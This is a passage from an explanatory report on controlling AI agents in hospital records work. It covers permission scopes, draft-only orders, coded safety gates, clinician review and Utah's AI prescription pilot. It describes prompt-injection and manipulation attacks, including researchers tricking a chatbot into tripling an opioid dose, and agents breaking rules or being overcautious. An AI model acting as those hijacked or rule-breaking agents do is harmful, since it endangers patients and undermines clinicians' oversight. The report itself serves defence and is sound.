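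4. The quarantined model reads the physiotherapy letter and returns only two dates and a number of sessions.
5. Before the agent types a value into the portal, the software checks that it belongs to this patient and that the insurer may read it.
6. If the check fails, the software blocks the entry and tells the agent why.

The check has to come before the agent types, because some forms transmit each entry immediately.

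Summers and colleagues tested rules of this kind. One allowed an agent to reveal a Social Security number only if it belonged to the patient named in the request. This rule would also catch mistakes, such as returning another patient's record because the agent couldn't find the right one. Across four benchmarks, rules like this cut the average rate of successful attacks and leaks from 30–74% to 0.2–14%. One of the benchmarks measured leaks of private data such as health records.

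Step 6 affects how many tasks the agent completes. On one benchmark, ending the task at the first violation reduced task completion by 36.2%, and a vague warning reduced it by 10.5%. When the software told the agent which rule it had broken and where to find permitted data, completion was 6.5% higher than with no defence.

These results depended on good rules. A model wrote the rules for each task from examples, people checked them, and some still blocked safe actions. A hospital would also have to label its records, which is easier for coded fields than for free text. One visit note may cover both a patient's back pain and her depression, and a single label can't separate them.

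### Leaks that remain when the recipient is legitimate

The hardest part of the form to control is the box for explaining why the patient needs the scan. The explanation has to draw on the chart, and software can't easily determine which details are necessary. CapLite sends a message only to a recipient the user named, and none of the 13,935 attacks on it succeeded, but it doesn't restrict the message's content. Shim and colleagues had a second model compare outgoing text with the protected records, which works when nothing from those records should leave. The insurer needs some details from the chart, so the second model would have to judge how much is enough, and it could be wrong.

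Attachments raise the same problem, since a visit note may mention the patient's depression. The hospital could prohibit attachments and send only separate fields, but the insurer might then refuse the request.

Checks on the destination also can't detect when someone else controls the patient's account. And once the data reaches the insurer, the hospital's software can't stop the insurer from keeping it too long or passing it on.

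Restricting data helps most here, and the hospital can limit the restriction to the step that sends something out. One session could read the full chart and draft the MRI order inside the EHR, so the earlier cancer would still inform the decision. A separate session could complete the form from a short list of approved facts. Even if hijacked, the second session could not reveal the depression note, because it would never have received that note. The free-text explanation would still need a separate check before going to the insurer.

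## How can software refuse an unsafe clinical action?

To prevent an agent from ordering the wrong drug, a hospital has to limit what the agent can change in the record and check each order before it takes effect. Controls on where data can go would not stop such an order, because it goes to the hospital's own pharmacy.

### Separate permissions to read and write

An app can get access to an EHR through SMART on FHIR, a standard in which the app requests "scopes". Each scope names a type of record and what the app may do with it. *SMART App Launch*, the specification from HL7, which maintains FHIR, distinguishes five operations: create, read, update, delete and search. A scope lists the operations it allows by their initials.

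| Scope | What it lets an agent do |
|---|---|
| `patient/*.rs` | Read and search everything available about one patient |
| `patient/AllergyIntolerance.rs` | Read and search that patient's allergies |
| `patient/MedicationRequest.c` | Create medication orders for that patient, but not read, change or delete them |
| `user/*.cruds` | Do anything in the record that the logged-in user can do |

A hospital can let an agent read one patient's whole chart but change nothing by granting only `patient/*.rs`. Write permission doesn't include read permission, so the hospital could also let an agent add entries to a chart it can't read.

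Scopes offer only coarse control, though. An app that adds blood pressure readings needs a scope that also lets it add any other kind of observation. A suffix can narrow a scope, for example to laboratory results, but HL7 does not yet require support for any particular suffix. A scope with an asterisk also covers types of data that the hospital adds later, such as genetic results. Scopes also don't check whether an order makes sense, so an agent with permission to create medication orders can create one for ten times the usual dose.

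### Orders that an agent can prepare but not activate

HL7's FHIR specification defines separate "intent" and "status" fields for each medication order. Together, they distinguish a suggestion, an order still being prepared and an order that staff should carry out.

| Entry | Intent | Status | Can staff act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Proposal | Usually active | No, it is only a suggestion |
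| Draft order | Order | Draft | No, it still needs sign-off or further checks |
| Active order | Order | Active | Yes |

HL7's *Medication request intent* defines a proposal as a suggestion that gives nobody authority to act. HL7's ballot version of the next release defines an order as giving that authority. An order with draft status does not give it yet. The NHS's *Implementation guidance for populating and consuming the FHIR MedicationRequest resource* describes a draft as work in progress that has not gone to the pharmacy.

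Permission to create orders doesn't by itself limit an agent to drafts, because the same request could create an active order if the status field were set to "active" instead of "draft". Software between the agent and the EHR therefore has to check that field and refuse anything except a draft. The hospital also has to withhold permission to update orders, or limit it to changes that leave the status alone, since the agent could otherwise make a draft active. Finally, the pharmacy's software has to ignore drafts, because the draft label has no effect if the receiving system doesn't check it.

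### Checking one medication order

Software can also catch some wrong drafts before a clinician sees them. For example, the agent might propose the usual dose of trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that contains a sulfonamide, for the woman with a urinary infection. Her record contains a severe allergic reaction from nine years ago and a recent sign of poor kidney function. The pseudocode below shows how a gate could handle the call. The patient's details and the limits are illustrative. eGFR measures kidney function, and lower numbers are worse.

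```
PROPOSED CALL (written by the model)
  create_order
    patient:  4471
    drug:     trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole
    dose:     960 mg, twice a day
    status:   draft

FACTS (fetched by the gate)
  task_patient = 4471           from the message that started the task
  allergies    = sulfonamides   severe reaction, 2017
  egfr         = 24             result from last month
  daily_limit  = 960 mg         pharmacy's table, for egfr below 30

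Software can check an agent's proposed medication order against a set of rules and record a reason for refusal for each rule the order breaks. The order must be a draft and must be for the patient named in the agent's task. The patient's allergy list must be available, and the drug must not contain a recorded allergen. The patient must also have an eGFR result, which measures kidney function, from the last 90 days, and the total daily dose must not exceed the daily limit.

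RESULT
  if there are no reasons:  save the draft
  otherwise:                refuse and return the reasons
```

Here the gate refuses the order because the patient had a severe reaction to sulfonamides in 2017 and the proposed 1,920 mg a day is over the 960 mg limit for her kidney function. It returns both reasons to the agent, which can then propose a different drug or refer the case to a clinician.

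The gate fetches the facts itself because the model may have misread them, or a letter written to mislead the model may have supplied false ones. It also refuses the order when a fact is missing. If it treated a missing kidney result as normal, it would approve the usual dose for patients whose kidney function is unknown. The hospital should run the check again when the clinician signs, in case a new result has arrived since the agent drafted the order.

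### The gate needs the record too

The gate can't apply the allergy and dose rules without the patient's record, so a hospital that withholds data from the agent has to give the gate its own permissions. Even then, a scope doesn't guarantee access to every entry. HL7 warns that a server may report a successful search but silently leave out results that the user behind the request isn't allowed to see. If the gate received an empty allergy list for this reason, it would approve the antibiotic. The gate needs either full access to the facts its rules use or a clear signal that something is missing.

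Refusals also reveal data. If the hospital hides the allergy from the agent, a refusal that reads "recorded allergy to sulfonamides" discloses it. A bare refusal reveals less, but the agent might then try one drug after another and infer the allergy from which ones are refused. Summers and colleagues also found, when they tested privacy rules, that vague warnings can make an agent less useful. Hiding an allergy from the agent and relying on the gate to block unsafe drugs therefore adds little privacy.

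A gate that checks orders can miss things that an agent with broad access would find. Simple rules work on coded fields, so if a patient's allergic reaction to a drug is recorded only in a letter from another hospital, the gate's allergy list is empty. An agent that reads the letter can avoid the drug. The gate and broad access can prevent different errors, which is a reason to use both.

### How many safety rules can become code?

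Software can enforce a rule only if someone has stated it precisely. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of AI agents and found that 61% gave the agent no safety rules. Another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining it.

The Carnegie Mellon University researchers then studied what they call symbolic guardrails, which are rules enforced by ordinary code rather than by a second language model that judges whether an action looks safe. One of their three test cases was MedAgentBench, the simulated EHR in which the best early model completed 70% of 300 tasks, such as checking a patient's record or ordering a drug.

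MedAgentBench came without a safety policy, so the researchers had language models write one. GPT-5.2 produced 50 requirements from a description of the assistant and its tools. An automated hazard analysis, which starts from possible harms and derives rules to prevent them, produced 5,138 candidates. Sampling, merging and splitting reduced these to 38, for a total of 88 requirements. No medical expert took part, so the policy may differ from one a hospital would write.

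Hong and colleagues set aside 31 of the 88, some because they concerned the hospital's data storage or assumed tools the agent didn't have. They judged that code could enforce 34 of the remaining 57, or 60%. The share was higher for the other two cases, at 82% for an airline's customer service agent and 94% for a voice assistant in a car.

Most of the 34 medical rules needed only simple code, such as code that compares a value in the call with one in the database. Five needed something more elaborate. For example, a rule that the agent must confirm a person's identity before it uses any other tool requires software that tracks the order of calls.

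Across the three cases, the requirements that code could not enforce were mainly about tone, invented information, the order of a conversation or common sense. A program can't easily tell whether an assistant has stayed neutral and avoided giving a medical opinion. Sometimes a vague requirement can be replaced with an exact rule. Software can't apply "prescribe opioids only when clearly necessary", but it can refuse any opioid prescription for more than seven days. However, this rule will block some longer courses that patients need and allow some short courses that they don't.

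The researchers wrote code for 23 of the 34 rules, and MedAgentBench already enforced one more. The remaining ten needed medical knowledge that the team didn't have, such as the right dosage units for each drug. A hospital pharmacist could supply this knowledge, but without it, the experiment left out some of the rules that matter most to patients.

### Results with and without the rules

Hong and colleagues ran GPT-5 on MedAgentBench in three set-ups. In the first, the agent composed its own web requests to the record system. In the second, it had eight named tools, each for one kind of request. The third added the 23 coded rules to those tools. In all three, the prompt contained the full written policy and another model played the user.

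They also wrote tasks in which the user tried to manipulate the agent into breaking a rule, and ran 50 of them. They did not measure task completion for these, since the agent was not supposed to do what the user asked.

| Set-up | Ordinary tasks with a violation | Ordinary tasks completed | Manipulation tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent composes its own requests | 39.0% | 64% | 78% |
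| Eight named tools | 23.0% | 59% | 62% |
| Eight named tools and coded rules | 0% | 67% | 0% |

The researchers could not classify another 9.7% of the ordinary tasks in which the agent composed its own requests.

The zeros in the bottom row follow from the design of the experiment. A violation meant a call that broke a coded rule, and the software refused every such call. The zeros therefore don't show that the agent was safe, because they don't cover the requirements that had no code, which were more than half of those in scope, or harms that nobody thought of.

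Without coded rules, GPT-5 broke an enforceable rule in almost a quarter of ordinary tasks, even though it had been given the policy and had named tools and a cooperative user. Better models reduce the problem but don't remove it. In the airline test, violations fell from 52% of tasks with GPT-4o to 20% with GPT-5. Both models are now old, and a current one may do better still.

The violation rates may overstate the danger. Six of the eight medical tools needed extra information before the software could check a rule. When the model couldn't supply it, the researchers counted the task as unsafe, even though the missing information didn't necessarily make the action harmful.

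That extra information is also a weak point in the gate. In the airline test, the software checked ticket ownership by comparing the ticket's owner with a customer number the agent supplied. If the agent supplied the owner's number while acting for someone else, the request would pass unless other software had confirmed who was asking. The patient number in a medical order carries the same risk, so the gate in the pseudocode takes it from the task.

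The agent completed more tasks with the rules than with the same tools alone, and the difference was statistically significant. The smaller gain over the agent that composed its own requests could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal with a clear reason lets the agent correct its mistake and try again instead of finishing with the wrong result. A rule about one kind of call also interferes with much less than FIDES and CaMeL do, which failed many ordinary tasks because they restrict everything that untrusted or private data might have influenced.

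The scores of 59% to 67% aren't directly comparable with the earlier 70%, because GPT-5 had to obey a long policy and obtain authorisation for each patient, which the earlier models did not have to do. GPT-5 also dates from August 2025, so current agents may score higher.

### ClinGuard's gates

Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, apply the same idea to work that takes several steps, such as moving a patient from hospital to a skilled nursing facility. The agent writes a structured proposal but can't carry it out. Separate software puts the proposal through five checks:

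1. The agent has permission to take this action for this patient.
2. Every claim in the proposal points to an entry in the record.
3. The proposal follows the hospital's and insurer's rules, and any earlier steps are complete.
4. Nothing is missing or inconsistent.
5. A named person is responsible, and anyone who has to sign has done so.

As soon as a proposal fails a check, the software returns it for revision, or blocks it and refers it to a person. High-risk orders stay as drafts until a clinician signs them. Where a rule uses a vague term such as "haemodynamic instability", the software looks for a measurement, which might be a mean blood pressure below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes. If the software has to interpret free text and the answer is uncertain, it can ask for a revision or refer the case, but it can't approve the proposal.

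The Duke University team tested the checks with deliberate faults, including an invented policy number, out-of-date patient data and a half-finished step that the proposal reported as complete. The software caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in proposals based on synthetic patients and 87.4% of 500 in proposals based on MIMIC-IV-FHIR, a version of the Boston research database in FHIR format.

Nearly all the misses with synthetic patients involved the removal of a required document. The original proposals already lacked a required document, so the check rejected both the original and altered versions. The researchers counted a catch only when the check rejected the altered version alone, so the true detection rate for that fault is probably higher than the 56.5% they report.

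A more serious limitation is that no proposal passed all five checks, because the records lacked required forms, insurance details and contacts. The test therefore can't show how often ClinGuard would allow correct proposals. The researchers also derived the faults from the checks, so the results don't show how many naturally occurring errors the software would catch.

ClinGuard is a proof of concept, and Wu and colleagues claim no clinical benefit. They propose a trial at Duke, and three of them are inventors on a pending patent application for the method. They have not connected it to a commercial EHR with write access, which suppliers restrict much more than read access. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, since the checks added about a tenth of a second to a process that took around 25 seconds. Outages might be one, because the software authorises nothing if it can't verify its rules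 or write to its log, and a hospital would need another way to work until it recovers.

### Limits in the operating system and read-only agents

In Yang and colleagues' design, the operating system enforces the limits on each agent. Each agent has its own user account and can open only the files its role allows. A patient's agent can write to her symptom log but not to her prescriptions. Only one agent at a time can write to a patient's files.

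A clinician's agent has permission to write medication orders, and file permissions can't distinguish a correct dose from a dangerous one. The hospital would have to build a dose check into the tools the agent uses. Yang and colleagues did not test whether the system enforced its limits.

A read-only agent cannot place a wrong order. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) describes a diagnostic agent that can read records but can't alter them or prescribe. A clinician has to approve any recommendation it makes to change treatment. The design also restricts what the agent can see, by letting it query only de-identified datasets. That is hard to reconcile with another part of the example, in which the agent summarises the charts of a clinician's own patients. For both to be true, other software would have to match each de-identified record to the right patient.

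The example comes from a general framework by three IBM employees, who propose a way to test it but report no results. Even if the framework worked as described, a wrong diagnosis from a read-only agent could still lead a doctor to order the wrong treatment.

### Permitted orders that are still wrong

The main objection to rule-based gates is that an order can satisfy every rule and still be wrong for the patient. In the fludrocortisone case from *PhysicianBench*, the model recommended a drug the woman didn't need. The recommendation might have passed checks on allergies, kidney function and dose. A rule requiring a diagnosis of disease in the adrenal glands themselves would have stopped it, but someone would have had to foresee the mistake to write that rule.

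With the coded rules in place, GPT-5 broke none of them in Hong and colleagues' tests, but it still failed a third of its tasks. Not all of those failures would have harmed a patient.

A gate that checks calls also can't detect when the agent fails to make a necessary one, such as an order for an urgent scan. ClinGuard's design partly addresses this by tracking each piece of work until it is complete and alerting a person when a step is overdue, but this works only for steps the hospital has listed in advance.

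More rules would catch more errors, but they would also block some good decisions. Zheng and colleagues would therefore have software refuse only actions that violate the most clear-cut parts of medical guidelines. For example, doctors should not give the cancer drug cetuximab for metastatic bowel cancer with an activating mutation in the KRAS gene, so the software would refuse that order. For less certain guidance, it would warn the clinician, who could override the warning by giving a reason and signing, since an oncologist may have good grounds to depart from a guideline when the standard treatments have run out.

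Zheng and colleagues have not built this system, but they suggest a practical way to test new rules. A hospital could run the rules on past cases and count how often they block a sound order or allow a bad one. It would need to repeat the test because some cancer guidelines change several times a year, and an outdated rule can block the treatment that doctors now recommend.

The objection is a good reason not to rely on gates alone, but it doesn't count against using them. A dose check takes few resources to run and works the same way at any hour. It can't supply clinical judgement, which still depends on the model, the clinician and the information each can read.

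### When the agent clicks instead of calling a tool

All these gates need a structured request that specifies the patient, the action and the details. A computer-use agent may send only a click, and a gate can't determine from the click's position whether the click will close a window or sign an order.

General safety rules are hard to write for agents that work by clicking on a screen. Of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents that Hong and colleagues reviewed, none had precise safety rules that applied across tasks. One had rules for individual tasks, such as asking permission before clicking the "Create group" button on a particular website. A hospital that relied on such rules would need one for every important button, and a page redesign could break them.

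The MedAgentBench results also suggest that agents break rules more often when their interface allows more actions. The agent that composed its own requests broke rules more often than the agent with eight named tools. A screen usually allows still more actions, but the evidence about screens is indirect because none of the agents in that experiment operated one.

A hospital can limit the agent within its own EHR by giving it an account that can prepare orders but not sign them. The EHR will then refuse the signature however the agent tries to enter it. The EHR can also apply its usual allergy and dose checks when the agent saves an order. The important checks have to block the order outright, because an agent can dismiss a warning just as a person can.

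The hospital can't change an insurer's portal in this way. It could have the agent produce a structured list of answers instead. The gate could then check them against the patient's record before ordinary software types them into the form, so the agent never touches the portal. However, someone has to write that software for each insurer and repair it when the portal changes, which is much of the work that computer-use agents are meant to save.

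The hospital could also let the agent fill in the form, then have software read the fields and apply the same rules to them before submission. This check would come too late if the form transmits each entry as the agent types it, and it would work only if the software could read every field correctly, including any that the page hides or fills in automatically.

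## When should a person approve the action, and how well does that work?

Coded rules can't determine whether an MRI is the right next step for a patient, or whether a reply will worry her needlessly. Hospitals usually leave these judgements to a clinician, who approves the agent's draft before it takes effect. This restriction depends on the clinician's attention, and in experiments doctors missed many errors in AI output.

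### Drafts that wait for a clinician

Usually, the software prepares a reply or an order, and nothing happens until a clinician accepts it, with or without changes. Researchers have studied this most often for replies to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies, published between 2023 and 2025, of replies drafted by language models. The live pilots ran mainly in the inbox of Epic's EHR. Clinicians used few of the drafts, nearly all drafts needed editing, and the time savings were inconsistent. Patient Care Online (2026) reported in July that a Dartmouth study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors also found that drafts often needed edits. The frequent edits at least suggest that clinicians were reading the drafts.

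### What the reviewer needs to see

A reviewer needs to know what the agent will do, who will receive the result, what data will leave and what evidence supports the action. For the patient with back pain, the approval screens might show the following.

| | MRI order | Insurer's form |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Activate an order for an MRI of the lower back | Submit a prior authorisation request |
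| Recipient | The radiology department | The insurer's name and portal, checked against the patient's policy |
| Data leaving | The order and the reason for the scan | Every field, and every page of any attachment |
| Evidence | The entries on her leg pain, physiotherapy and X-ray, and any history of cancer | The chart entry behind each date and treatment |

The reviewer should see evidence taken directly from the record. If they see only the agent's summary, a mistake the agent makes in reading the record, or a hostile letter that fools it, can mislead the reviewer too. SC Media reported that researchers at the security firm Mindgard tricked a chatbot from Doctronic, a company whose software also renews prescriptions in Utah, into tripling a dose of the opioid OxyContin in a clinical note. The note could then go to a clinician for approval. The clinician would be more likely to notice the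 change if the screen also showed the patient's current prescription.

Links to the chart help less with omissions, because a draft that leaves out an earlier cancer has no link to it. Separate software could list important diagnoses that the draft doesn't mention, but it would need access to the full chart. A hospital that hides part of the history from the agent should therefore still show it to the reviewer.

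Approval should cover only the exact content on the screen, so the agent needs new approval if it later changes a field. Some portals transmit each entry as the agent types it, so for those the nurse would have to approve a list of answers before the agent opens the form.

Restricting the agent's data can make the review easier. If the session that completes the form receives only a short list of facts, the nurse has perhaps a dozen fields to check. If the agent can attach whole visit notes, she has to read every page to make sure none mentions the patient's depression.

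### How many errors do reviewers catch?

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the most relevant experiment, a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area each handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions, and the researchers checked whether the doctors' edits corrected them.

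On average, the 20 doctors missed two thirds of the four faulty drafts. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Yet 90% called the drafts trustworthy, and 75% called them safe to use.

The study was small, and a doctor who knows the patient might notice more errors. But 22% of the study's drafts were faulty, compared with about 1% in OpenAI's inbox evaluation. Doctors who rarely see an error may check less carefully than the doctors in the simulation did.

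Review works much better in some settings. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A likely reason is that transcription errors often produce odd sentences, while a language model's errors can read as smoothly as the rest of the draft.

AI advice can also mislead doctors who chose to consult it. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough scrutiny. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the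 doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

| | Unmodified advice | Errors in half the cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Only half of the second group's cases contained errors, so the effect on the cases with errors was probably larger than the averages suggest. The doctors were diagnosing patients rather than approving an agent's actions, but an approver also has to decide whether to trust a plausible recommendation.

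A follow-up trial suggests that showing doctors more information alongside the AI's advice can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained doctors assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour based on the judgements of three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

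A hospital could add similar ratings to its approval screen. But the extra models that produce the ratings might need access to the patient's data, and a favorable rating on a wrong draft could make the reviewer less careful.

### What medication alerts show

Hospitals have long asked doctors to reconsider risky prescriptions, and doctors usually continue with the order. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) estimates that clinicians override 79.8% of warnings about drug interactions. This preprint has not been peer reviewed, but an earlier analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found a higher rate, 90%.

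Many alerts are irrelevant, so a high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians are careless. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, many of which had experts judge whether overrides were justified. The share of justified overrides ranged from 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts and from 27% to 87.5% for kidney-related alerts, and one study in the review had a figure of only 12%. All five studies that examined patient harm linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events.

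Making an override harder does not necessarily make it rare. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a hospital where doctors had to contact a pharmacist for a password, which changed every day, to override an alert. They still overrode 65.3% of the alerts, but after a pharmacist had explained the danger, so these overrides were at least deliberate.

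Fewer alerts may work better. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes an academic medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. After a redesign cut alerts by 75%, clinicians accepted the system more readily. An agent that asks for permission at every step could cause the same problem.

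### How many errors get through?

As with wrong orders, the number of unsafe replies that get past review is the number of unsafe drafts multiplied by the share that reviewers miss. At the error rate in OpenAI's inbox evaluation, 2,000 AI-drafted replies a day would include about 20 unsafe ones. The volume and the 250-day working year in this table are assumptions.

| Share of unsafe drafts caught | Unsafe replies sent per day | Per year |
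|---|---|---|
| One third, as in the simulation by Biro and colleagues | 13.3 | About 3,300 |
| Half (assumed) | 10 | 2,500 |
| 88%, as for speech-recognition notes | 2.4 | About 600 |

Doctors have little time to review drafts more carefully. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* reports that primary care doctors typically spend an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages, or 36 seconds each. Many of these messages need no reply, so the average is only a rough guide. At that rate, reviewing 2,000 drafts a day would take 20 staff hours.

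In simulations covered by *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. Reviewing all 2,000 replies at that pace would take 150 hours a day, the full working time of about 19 people. That would probably use up most of the time the agent was supposed to save.

### Approval only for riskier actions

A hospital could instead require approval only for actions above a certain level of risk and let the agent take other actions alone. It would judge an action's risk by how badly an error could harm someone, whether anyone could reverse the error, and how many patients it could affect.

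| Action | Severity of an error | Can staff reverse it? | Patients affected | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a routine appointment | Usually low | Yes, if they notice in time | One | No approval, but a log entry |
| Save a draft MRI order | Low until someone signs it | Yes | One | No approval until signing |
| Activate a drug order | Potentially high | Only until the patient takes the drug | One | A clinician approves |
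| Submit the insurer's form | Moderate | They can withdraw the request but not the data | One | A nurse approves the exact content |
| Send a test reminder to 5,000 patients | Usually low | No | 5,000 | Staff approve the text and the list |

One high rating should be enough to require approval. If the hospital averaged the ratings, low ratings for severity and number of patients could offset a high rating for data that nobody can take back. Software outside the model should assign the ratings, since a hijacked agent might describe a dangerous action as routine.

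Whether this prevents more errors than a quick look at everything depends on how well the hospital sorts the draft replies. In a hypothetical example, clinicians spend 4.5 minutes on each of the riskiest 200 of the 2,000 replies and catch 90% of the errors in them. This takes 15 hours instead of 20, and the other 1,800 replies go out without review.

| Share of the 20 unsafe drafts that are in the reviewed group | Unsafe replies sent per day |
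|---|---|
| 80% | 5.6 |
| 60% | 9.2 |
| 37% | 13.3, the same as a quick review of everything |
| 10%, no better than random selection | 18.2 |

The calculation treats all errors as equally serious. If the sorting also sends the most dangerous drafts to reviewers, the benefit is greater than calculated. A hospital should have someone check a random sample of the unreviewed replies, or it won't find out if a supposedly safe category contains serious errors.

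Some people argue that doctors' involvement will make care worse. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* quotes a viewpoint in *JAMA* predicting that AI alone is likely to outperform both doctors and doctors working with AI on cognitive tasks. The writers expect the gap to grow as models improve and doctors lose skills by relying on them. Two of the writers, the chief executive of Curai Health and the founder of Khosla Ventures, have a commercial interest in AI.

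The automation-bias trials don't test this prediction, because they compared doctors who received good advice with doctors who received bad advice, not doctors against AI working alone. Even if the prediction is right about diagnosis, a hospital would still need a rule or a person to decide who may receive a patient's data, however accurate the model is.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing a gradual move away from having a person approve every action. Since January 2026, Doctronic's software has handled requests to renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company if Doctronic follows a contract with safety and privacy protections, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

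The contract limits the software to about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists the exclusions as controlled substances, injectable drugs, drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, and short courses of antibiotics. The software also can't start a new prescription or change a treatment plan.

Human review decreases in three phases in Doctronic's Utah pilot. In the first, a doctor must approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Healthesystems reports that this phase covers the first 250 patients, and that for the next 1,000, doctors will check every renewal after it is sent. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases. In both accounts, the system would then send renewals before a doctor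 had seen them. Pharmacists would still know that a renewal came from AI and could refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

#### What the first five months showed

The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The software referred the remaining 28% of requests to a doctor, and doctors judged 31% of these referrals too cautious.

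If the 97% refers to recommended renewals, then for about 2% of all requests (3% of 72%), the software would have renewed a prescription when neither doctor supported it. These renewals were not necessarily harmful. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* says that doctors who didn't immediately agree wanted more information, such as laboratory results.

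The results are encouraging but don't establish that the software is safe without review. The sample was small, and the doctors worked for Doctronic. Their agreement may partly reflect automation bias, since they relied on information the software had gathered. The state has started an independent review. About seven months after launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase.

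In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot to be suspended immediately, saying it had learned about it only after the launch. The policy office and the board have since set up a joint working group. The state has approved a second pilot, in which Legion Health's chatbot renews some psychiatric prescriptions for stable patients, according to OECD's *Utah Approves AI Chatbot to Renew Psychiatric Medication Prescriptions* (2026).

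#### Can a short drug list replace the patient's record?

Doctronic's software does not have to read a patient's EHR. It can rely on Surescripts, which shows the prescriptions a patient has filled but may not show a recent kidney test, a pregnancy or a doctor's decision to stop a drug. In its May memorandum, the policy office considered requiring access to the EHR.

The office recommended against this, partly because an estimated 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and might lose access to the service. Missed medication also harms people. The office argued that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which the full record matters most. It proposed that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free telehealth appointment, and that Doctronic record the reason if they refuse.

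This is a reasonable case for restricting actions to reduce the need for data. But the office's other proposals show that the original list was too broad. The office wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms. It proposed that patients taking the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban or the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel answer questions about bleeding before every renewal, see a doctor regularly and have current laboratory results on file. It also proposed a blood test for patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone. The software, or the doctor supervising it, would then need some of the data that the list was supposed to make unnecessary.

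#### What the security tests showed

In March, Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reported Mindgard's tests of Doctronic's public chatbot. The researchers got the chatbot to triple an OxyContin dose and spread false claims about vaccines, but they did not test the separate system used in the Utah pilot. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told MedCity News (2026) that producing unsafe text does not authorise a prescription.

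The restriction on actions matters here because OxyContin is a controlled substance, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page says hard stops prevent the system from dispensing such drugs without authorisation. About three months after launch, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. But a hard stop on opioids wouldn't help if an attacker, or a patient eager for a renewal, got the software to falsely record that someone taking a blood thinner had no bleeding. That drug is on the permitted list, so a doctor or another check would have to find the false statement.

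### Authority that depends on evidence

On 13 October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), a national organisation of US doctors, released a framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. Its main principle is that an agent should earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it through demonstrated performance. Kallur, in a summary for the *National Law Review*, lists four matters for health care providers to settle:

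- Function: what the agent does, for which patients and in what setting.
- Evidence and risk: how well it performs, and what happens if it fails.
- Authority and oversight: what it may do, and who supervises it.
- Accountability: who is responsible, based on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

The AMA wants providers to reassess the evidence and the agent's authority regularly. A hospital might begin by requiring approval of every reply, order and form from the MRI agent. If replies about appointment times proved reliably correct, the hospital could let the agent send those without approval while a clinician continued to sign every order. A new model or a rise in errors would be a reason to require approval again until there was fresh evidence.

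The framework is not binding, and a hospital still has to decide how much evidence is enough. If reviewers find no harmful errors in n cases, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. After 250 cases without a harmful error, that upper limit is 1.2%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000 such cases.

That calculation assumes that reviewers catch every harmful error. If they catch only a third, the upper limit after 250 cases is about 3.6%. A hospital could estimate its reviewers' catch rate by adding drafts with known errors to the review queue and using software to stop staff from sending them. Without this estimate, the hospital might give an agent more authority because inattentive reviewers missed its errors.

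Accountability can also affect how carefully people review, because a clinician who expects blame for rejecting AI advice has a reason to accept it. In November, the AMA adopted a policy of seeking legal protection for doctors who reject AI advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*.

### What a hospital can do after approval

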